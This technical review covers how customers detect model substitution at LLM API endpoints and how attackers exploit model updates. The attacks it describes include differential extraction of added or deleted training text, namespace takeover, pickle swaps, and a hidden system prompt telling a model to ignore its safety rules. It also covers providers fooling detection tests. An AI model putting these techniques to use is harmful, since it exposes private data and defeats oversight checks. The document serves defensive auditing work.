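| One-word answers | Does it match? Which model is it? | Text, plus answers from known models | About 120 one-token responses |
| Hardware attestation | Does it match? | The provider's cooperation | One signed report |

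### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test. The customer sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference, which can be a copy of the weights on the customer's own hardware or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test then measures how similar the responses to each prompt are within each sample and between the two:

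distance = similarity within sample 1 + similarity within sample 2 − 2 × similarity between the samples

The similarity of two responses is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose two responses from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two responses from different sources agree at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical models, it would be about zero.

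To find out whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the customer pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates the distance and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the splits give a distance of 6 or more, the two sources probably differ.

With 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions of five open models a median of 77.4 percent of the time. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave responses that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. By this measure, Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

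A trivial formatting difference can also make the test reject a model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the test rejected Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time, because the API left out the space at the start of each response. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

### Tracking token probabilities

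Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025, published at ICLR 2026) use these values to monitor endpoints cheaply. They repeatedly send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. They then average each candidate's log probability before and after a given date, and use random splits of the data to judge whether the averages differ by more than chance.

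They need averages because the same input can give different probabilities even when the model and hardware don't change. The engine processes each request in a batch with others, and the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Each sum is rounded, so the order affects the result. A calculator that keeps three digits gives 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Chauvin and colleagues cite work by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab that traces the variation to batch size. On a large service, successive requests may also go to different GPUs.

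The team tested log-probability tracking on 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. The score was how often a method ranked an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and Model Equality Testing 0.670. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and changes the model far less, was hard to detect with any of the methods.

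Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at the prices the team assumed for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra questions. These amounts cover one response to each prompt per hour, so a test that compares two sets of ten responses needs about ten hours of data after a change.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. None of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. Nebius declined to give details but said it makes changes regularly.

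The method works only if the API returns log probabilities, and just 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter did. A provider can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum number of output tokens. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

### Prompts with two nearly equal answers

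A customer who sees only text can get similar sensitivity by choosing the right prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that uses prompts for which the two most likely response tokens are almost equally probable.

It works because of the temperature setting, which divides the model's scores for each token before the model turns them into probabilities. If tokens A and B are the only serious candidates and A's score is higher by d, then at temperature T

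probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d / T))

At an exact tie, d is zero and the model outputs A half the time. Suppose an update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's probability rises to 50.2 percent, but at a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73 percent. For an ordinary prompt, where A is already well ahead, the model outputs A every time at a low temperature, before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change grows without limit for tied prompts and disappears for all other prompts.

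Rounding and variations in batch size make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should be extremely rare. To find them, B3IT sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It found at least one usable prompt at 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. B3IT then collects 50 reference responses to each of five such prompts, and each later check collects three responses per prompt.

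B3IT scored 0.90 on altered open models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative scored 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

The team also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. Together AI recorded one in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two more changes occurred at other providers and involved a DeepSeek model that Together had replaced a few days earlier. The team doesn't explain the other five. The monitored endpoints were inexpensive, so the result doesn't show how often the largest providers change their models.

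### How many responses does a small shift take?

Suppose a near-tied prompt produces token A 50 percent of the time before a change and 70 percent afterwards. In ten responses, A would appear about five times before the change and about seven times after. But even without a change, A would appear seven or more times in ten responses 17 percent of the time, so ten responses aren't enough to detect the change reliably.

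The formula for comparing two versions' failure rates also works here, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.7. The share of A could have moved in either direction, so a 5 percent risk of a false alarm requires u = 1.96. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift, v is again 0.842:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.2² ≈ 90

The customer therefore needs about 90 responses from before the change and 90 from after it. If they already have thousands from before, about 47 new ones are enough.

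A customer who runs this test every day with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would get about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing the risk to 0.1 percent would cut that to about one every three years, but the test would then need 196 responses from each period.

B3IT needs only 15 responses because it detects a larger shift, in which one of the two tied tokens disappears and all three responses to each prompt are the same. If nothing has changed, a 50:50 prompt gives three identical responses a quarter of the time, but five such prompts all do so only once in 1,024 checks. The monitoring rule required an average shift of about 50 percentage points that lasted at least four days, so it would have missed a change from 50 to 70 percent. If the API returned token probabilities, each response would show the shift directly, and a few responses would probably be enough.

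### Using the same prompts everywhere

B3IT has to find new prompts for each endpoint, and perhaps again after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which avoids this by using a fixed set of prompts that works for any model. Stability Monitor converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and compares the vectors over time. It adds up the evidence from successive checks, so a small but lasting shift eventually triggers an alarm.

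The system uses 800 short requests per check, compared with 15 for B3IT. In controlled tests, it detected a change of model family, version, serving software or quantisation at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Customers can also compare providers by sending them all the same prompts. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 on DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable. When the system flagged another provider, Parasail, that December, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. An alarm can therefore be correct even when the weights haven't changed. Whatever the cause, it is sensible for a customer to rerun the security tests after an alarm.

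### Checking against the real weights

If a model's weights are public, a customer can run a genuine copy and check whether the endpoint's responses are typical of it. In the rank-based uniformity test, Zhu and colleagues send each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once and generate 100 responses to each on their own copy. They score every response by how high its tokens stood in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens. If the endpoint's response scores above 93 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.93. Across the prompts, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the endpoint runs the genuine model, and tend to bunch together if it runs a different one.

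The test sends each prompt only once, and the prompts look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider has trouble recognising that it is being tested. Model Equality Testing, by contrast, usually repeats each prompt several times.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of responses that came from a substitute from zero to 100 percent and averaged the detection rates. The averages were 39 to 64 percent for 4-bit versions of three small models, but only 5 to 13 percent for 8-bit versions, little better than the 5 percent false-alarm rate. The test detected a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules much more often, with averages of 86 to 90 percent.

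These experiments assumed that the customer's copy used the same settings as the endpoint. Honest providers may use a different temperature, add a default system prompt or discourage repetition, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measured how well tests detect substitution when they have to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, adapted versions of the rank-based test and Model Equality Testing never detected a provider that answered 10 percent of requests with another model.

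API-TAIL's own method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of responses, then counts the responses that are very unlikely under the claimed model at that temperature. It flagged endpoints that served only the claimed model at most 6.9 percent of the time. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings, it detected substitution of 10 percent of the responses at least 69 percent of the time. But in one test, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, it never detected 10 percent substitution and detected 25 percent substitution only 7 percent of the time.

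### Which known model is it?

When asked for a random number, a model gives some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these patterns to identify models. Bruckner asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals and similar one-word answers in four languages, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. The survey cost less than $35.

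To check which model an endpoint runs, the customer compares its answers with those of a trusted copy of the claimed model and rejects the claim if they differ by more than a set limit. Lowering the limit catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. At the limit where the two error rates were equal, each was 7.3 percent with the full set of questions and 10.6 percent with about 120 one-token requests.

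These error rates are too high to justify an accusation based on one test. If five of 100 endpoints serve the wrong model, an error rate of 7.3 percent would produce about seven false alarms and at most five correct ones. Bruckner also had to exclude models with hidden reasoning that customers can't turn off, so the method doesn't cover every leading model.

Identifying a model from scratch is harder than checking a claim about which model it is. Bruckner's method assigned models to the right family 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that LLMmap, an earlier method that sends eight specially written questions, told 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy. However, LLMmap's designers deliberately made it insensitive to small changes, so it's unsuitable for monitoring updates.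 It also compares each endpoint with a list of known models, so it can't name any others.

### An audit of three relays

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for relays that sell access to leading models in countries where the developers don't. They found 17, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Anonymous individuals run 15 of them. Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited eight models on each of three popular relays, a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, Model Equality Testing, and benchmarks of ability and safety.

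Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the LLMmap check because their responses most resembled those of a different model. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from it. On one relay, GPT-4o mini looked like a small open Qwen model, although the relay charged 9 percent more than OpenAI. On two relays, DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like the non-reasoning version.

Chance can't explain so many failures. In a trial where the researchers knew which model each endpoint served, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3 percent of the time. That rate would produce, on average, fewer than one false failure in 24.

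The identities of the substitutes are less certain. In four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, which doesn't look like an attempt to save money. On two relays, the model offered as GPT-5 resembled an open model with only 9 billion parameters, yet scored 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small could hardly do so well, so these relays may have used a model missing from LLMmap's list or altered the requests. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it or show that the operator meant to deceive.

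Passing the check didn't guarantee normal performance either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three relays, but answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the relays reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

The safety tests used four known jailbreaks and scored responses from 0 (harmless) to 1. With one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the relays, so a researcher who tested it through a relay would have thought Gemini 2.5 Flash safer than it was. With another jailbreak, GPT-5 mini scored close to zero both through OpenAI (0.02) and on one relay (0.04).

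### When the provider wants to pass the test

A provider that knows customers are testing it can try to hide a model substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to hide one and concluded that no software-only detection method was reliable against a determined provider.

The simplest way for a provider to hide a model substitution is to substitute only some of the responses. When an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 20 percent of requests, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model its name doesn't help much, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different name. Token probabilities are stronger evidence,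 but the provider can stop returning them.

A weaker model can also imitate a stronger one. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) show in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a dishonest provider can cheaply make a weaker model pass several common fingerprint checks while keeping it useful for ordinary requests. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such cheap imitation can't be exact for every input. Varied and unpublished prompts therefore make imitation harder, but a customer can send only a limited number of them.

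A failed check is more informative than a passed one, once the customer has ruled out differences in settings and formatting. A pass shows only that this test found no difference with this number of requests.

### What trusted hardware can prove

Attestation provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Some processors and GPUs, including NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, can run software in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of what it loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the hash covers the serving software and the weights, and matches the expected value, the customer has strong evidence that the expected software was running the expected model.

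The customer still has to trust the manufacturer and know which hash to expect. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a way to distribute or check the hashes of the weights. If the developer of a closed model published a hash, customers could confirm that they were getting the official version, but they couldn't use the hash to check how it behaves. The encrypted connection also has to end inside the protected area, because otherwise a relay could show a genuine report and send the request elsewhere. System prompts and filters outside that area can change without affecting the hash. Faulty software can also pass attestation, so attestation wouldn't by itself have revealed the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025.

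Cai and colleagues measured the cost for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 GPU:

| Measure | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTFT, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| TTFT, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |

A busy provider would care most about the last row, and a 3 percent loss is small. The test doesn't measure the loss for a large model spread over many GPUs.

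Cryptographic proofs could avoid the need for special hardware, but Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Both approaches require the provider's cooperation. Honest providers could offer attestation as a selling point, but a relay that substitutes models has good reason not to offer it.

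## How can attackers exploit the update itself?

Attackers can learn what the developer added to the training data or deleted from it by comparing the old and new versions of a model. If a deployment fetches its model by name, they may also be able to put a different file under that name.

### What two versions reveal together

Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text. A single model's probabilities are hard to interpret, because common phrases score high whether or not they came from private data. An older version that never saw the text provides a baseline.

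Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, turn this comparison into a differential score:

differential score = sum over all tokens of (probability in new model − probability in old model)

Each probability is the chance the model gives a token after reading the tokens before it. Suppose a company adds its staff's emails to the training data, and an attacker tests two sentences in which each word is one token.

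| Sentence | Old model | New model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta sold her Leeds flat | 0.01, 0.02, 0.30, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.50, 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 | 1.62 |
| Thank you for your help | 0.04, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.04, 0.91, 0.70, 0.61, 0.31 | 0.03 |

The new model gives the thank-you about eight times the probability of the sentence about Marta, so her sentence wouldn't stand out from the new model's probabilities alone, but it does in the differential score. To look for deleted text, the attacker subtracts the new probabilities from the old ones instead.

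An attacker with no particular sentence in mind can search for one by extending short phrases one token at a time and keeping those with the highest scores.

### Early experiments

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested small models, including a four-layer transformer and a recurrent network sized for suggesting words on a phone. They added five-word test phrases to the training data and recovered some phrases made of rare words, even when these accounted for only one in a million training tokens.

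Another experiment used one model trained on Reddit comments and a new model trained on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. That phrase appeared six times in the messages and never in the comments. A search that used only the new model didn't find it among the top 10,000 results.

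Some high-scoring phrases never appeared in the messages. For example, the messages contained "our troops surrounded village", not "Saudi troops surrounded village". An attacker can therefore learn the right topic but still get an important detail wrong.

*Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) studied small classifiers, including image models with two convolutional layers trained on 10,000 images. The attacker sent the same 100 inputs to the model before and after an update and compared the answers. After an update with a single photo, the attack identified the photo's category 96 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. After an update with 100 photos, it identified the most common category among them only 29 percent of the time.

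Salem and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the new images, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* that the results didn't look much like the originals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied deletion, which privacy laws in several places let people request. They measured how often an attack gives a deleted record a higher score than a record that was never in the training data. For one decision-tree classifier, an attack on the old model alone succeeded about half the time, no better than chance, while an attack on both versions succeeded 89 percent of the time.

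Detecting a deletion can matter even if the attacker learns nothing else about the record. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a particular disease, learning that a person's record was deleted reveals that the person has the disease. Most of the tests deleted a single record, which makes the comparison easiest, but the attack also worked when several records were deleted at once.

### Tests on newer language models

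Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested the safest known form of deletion, which is to train again without the unwanted data. They fine-tuned language models on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of them. The attacker knows the beginning of a deleted text and scores each possible next token by

score = (old probability)^w / (new probability)^(w − 1)

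A larger w gives more weight to the difference between the versions. Suppose the next word in a deleted medical note is "lupus". The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.40 and "lupus" 0.30. After the deletion, "asthma" stays at 0.40 and "lupus" falls to 0.10. With w = 2, "asthma" scores 0.40 and "lupus" scores 0.90, so the attack selects "lupus" even though the old model ranked "asthma" higher. The attack considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the old model, which keeps the text coherent.

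The table shows how often an attacker recovered the rest of a text exactly.

| Deleted texts and model | New model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 (7B) | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers, Llama 2 (7B) | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Synthetic patient records | 0% | 14% | 21% |

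Deletion worked well against attackers who had only the new model. It increased the risk only from attackers who also had the old model, and they could already recover some of the text. In the first four rows, the attacker also knew the first half of each passage, which is a strong assumption when the document is private.

A company that fine-tunes a public model creates a similar pair of versions, because anyone can download the original. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) use the original to test whether a given text was in the private training data. They look only at tokens that the fine-tuned model failed to predict, because training adjusts the model most strongly on those. They divide the total rise in log probability at these tokens, from the original to the fine-tuned model, by the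 total fall. If the rises add up to 6 and the falls to 2, the score is 3.

The table shows how many of the training texts this method found when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of other texts. The training texts all came from a set of news articles. Full fine-tuning changes all of the weights, whereas LoRA does not.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
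| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

If one candidate text in 100 were in the training data, about half of the attack's positive results for the fully fine-tuned Llama model would be correct, compared with 15 percent for the LoRA version. LoRA doesn't always protect this well. On medical abstracts, the attack found 46.4 percent of the texts used to train an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with LoRA. For Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, it found 3.4 to 7.4 percent, depending on the data. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites another attack, LoRA-Leak, that also succeeds by using the public base model as a reference.

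Larger training sets weaken the signal. When Ilić and colleagues increased the number of training texts from 10,000 to 250,000, the chance that a training text outscored another text fell from 87 to 72 percent. They don't claim that the method works on data from a model's original training on web text, where each document has much less influence. These results therefore apply more to a company's private fine-tuned model than to two successive releases of a leading commercial model, which usually differ in many other ways.

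### Which defences reduce the leak?

These attacks on language models need token probabilities from both versions. Anyone who downloads both sets of weights can compute these probabilities. An attacker using an API needs the probabilities of particular tokens, including unlikely ones, but many services return only text or a short list of the most likely tokens.

Withholding probabilities forces an attacker to send more requests. The attacker can still estimate them by repeating a request, but a token with a probability of 0.001 appears only about once in 1,000 responses. In the tests by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, returning only the new model's most likely tokens made the extracted phrases less revealing. For the classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested, showing only the highest probability didn't stop the attack, but showing only the predicted label did. However, the survey *Machine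 Unlearning* (2024) describes a later attack that needs only labels, so hiding probabilities isn't a complete defence.

Once a provider retires the old version, attackers can no longer query it. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that this prevents them from comparing the two versions, which is true only if nobody kept a copy of the old model or its outputs. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker may have saved the old model's probabilities during an earlier attempt, and a developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded. Providers usually keep old snapshots available for a while, but they could immediately retire a model that still contains data they have promised to delete.

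The new model alone can also reveal a deletion. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), stock refusals and unusually low probabilities can show that a developer tried to remove a text. These signs come mainly from methods that edit an existing model instead of retraining it. The paper proposes hiding them from outside queries.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. The developer limits each record's influence on a training step and adds random noise. A parameter called ε sets the strength of the guarantee:

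probability of any outcome with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 5, the factor e^ε is about 148, so the guarantee is already weak. For a group of ten records, ε becomes ten times as large.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that differentially private training with ε = 5 reduced a test phrase's differential score from 3.94 to less than 0.001. But the model's next-word prediction accuracy fell from about 23 to 12 percent, and it mostly produced very common words. Wu and colleagues also added noise during training. When they added enough to remove most of the attacker's gain, the model performed barely better on the remaining texts than it had before fine-tuning.

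Mixing in harmless data helps only a little. When Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, extraction became only slightly less successful. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues got better results by training on private data first and public data afterwards, then releasing only the final model. One phrase's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. This method can help when a developer adds private data, but it isn't suitable for deletion because the final model is still built from one that learned the private text.

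### When a familiar name leads to another file

Operators who run open models often download them from Hugging Face, a public platform where a model's address consists of the author's name and the model's name. If an author deletes their account, someone else can register the same account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker can use this to replace a model.

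If a model disappears along with its author's account, downloads fail until an attacker registers the name and uploads another model at the same address, so operators have some warning. There may be no warning if the author transferred the model to a new owner before deleting the account, because Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one and downloads keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model at the old address, Hugging Face serves that model instead of redirecting.

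Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names among the models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered for deployment. On each platform, they took over one such name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and deployed it. Both tests gave them access to the environment running the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

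Google received a report of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. An attacker who claims a missing author's name before the next scan might still get a replacement model deployed. Even without malicious code, a replacement with altered weights could give wrong medical advice or respond to a secret trigger while the service appears healthy.

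Even when a customer chooses the right model file, an attacker may be able to swap it before it reaches the server. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, found that this was possible with two versions of the Python software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If the customer didn't choose a storage location, the software used one whose name it derived from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether that location existed but not who owned it. An attacker could create the location first, receive the customer's model there and replace the model before Google's service read it.

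In Hadad's test, the swap took about 1.4 seconds and the service read the file about a second later. The replacement used pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens it. An attacker could also use the stolen credentials to read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project. Google completed the repair in version 1.148.0 on 15 April 2026 by adding an ownership check to the random names it had introduced two weeks earlier. Unit 42 did not see anyone exploit the flaw outside its research, according to The Hacker News (2026).

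### Hashes, signatures and provenance

The most direct protection is a content hash. The operator records the hash of the approved file and compares it with the hash of the file about to load. If the hash function is secure, an attacker can't feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific commit, which is one recorded state of a model's repository. Git, which stores these repositories, derives a commit's ID from its contents. If an attacker takes over the repository's name but doesn't have the requested commit, the download fails. A label such as "main" or "latest" doesn't give this protection because its owner can move it to a different commit. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a scanned copy in storage that the operator controls.

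The details of the check matter:

- The expected hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change. A hash on the same page as the download is useless if the attacker controls the page.
- The check has to cover everything that affects the model, including its configuration, tokeniser, chat template and any code.
- It has to happen on the server just before loading. A check before upload would have missed the swap in Hadad's test, and a check after opening a pickle file comes too late.

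A digital signature means the operator doesn't need to obtain a new hash for every release. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and the operator checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who takes over an abandoned account doesn't get the old owner's private key, but they can sign files with their own key, so the operator has to require the original publisher's. If a model changes hands, the old owner should sign a statement naming the new owner's key. An attacker who steals a publisher's key can sign updates that pass the check until the publisher revokes the key and operators learn of the revocation.

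A provenance record for a model file lists the base model, the versions of the training data and code, the system that ran the training, and when it ran. If someone later finds that a dataset contained malicious examples, the operator can use these records to identify every affected model. The training system should include the file's hash in the record and sign the record, so that nobody can attach it to another model. An attacker who controlled that system could still sign a false record. If a public record describes the new data in detail, attackers can also use it to work out what to look for when comparing versions.

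Customers of a hosted API can't check any of this themselves, because they never receive the file. They depend on the provider's checks or on hardware attestation.

### Reinstalling an old version

An old file still passes hash and signature checks after someone discovers a fault in it, so an attacker who controls a download server or deployment setting can offer the old version again. This attack, called a forced downgrade, might bring back a model with a known jailbreak, data that the developer had deleted, or a release of vLLM that a single customer can crash.

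To prevent attackers from reinstalling an older version of a model, the publisher can sign a numbered list of approved versions, and the installer can refuse any list with a lower number than the last one it accepted. The list also needs an expiry date, because an attacker could otherwise withhold new lists and keep the installer on an outdated one. The installer has to store the last accepted number where the attacker can't reset it. If the number is stored on the same server as the model, restoring the whole server from a backup could reset both.

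This protection must still allow legitimate rollbacks. Suppose list 41 approves version 8 of a model, and that version turns out to be faulty. The publisher can issue list 42, which approves version 7 again. Installers accept list 42 because its number is higher than 41, but they still reject an attacker's copy of list 40, even if it also names version 7. If version 7 has a serious security fault too, the publisher should repair it before approving it again.

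### What a valid signature doesn't show

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe or that anyone tested it. A publisher can sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a hidden trigger. The signature also doesn't cover the system prompt or the serving software.

A tester can sign a separate report that lists the model's hash, the configuration and the results. Operators can then confirm that the tests apply to the file they are about to install, but they still have to judge whether the tests were good enough.
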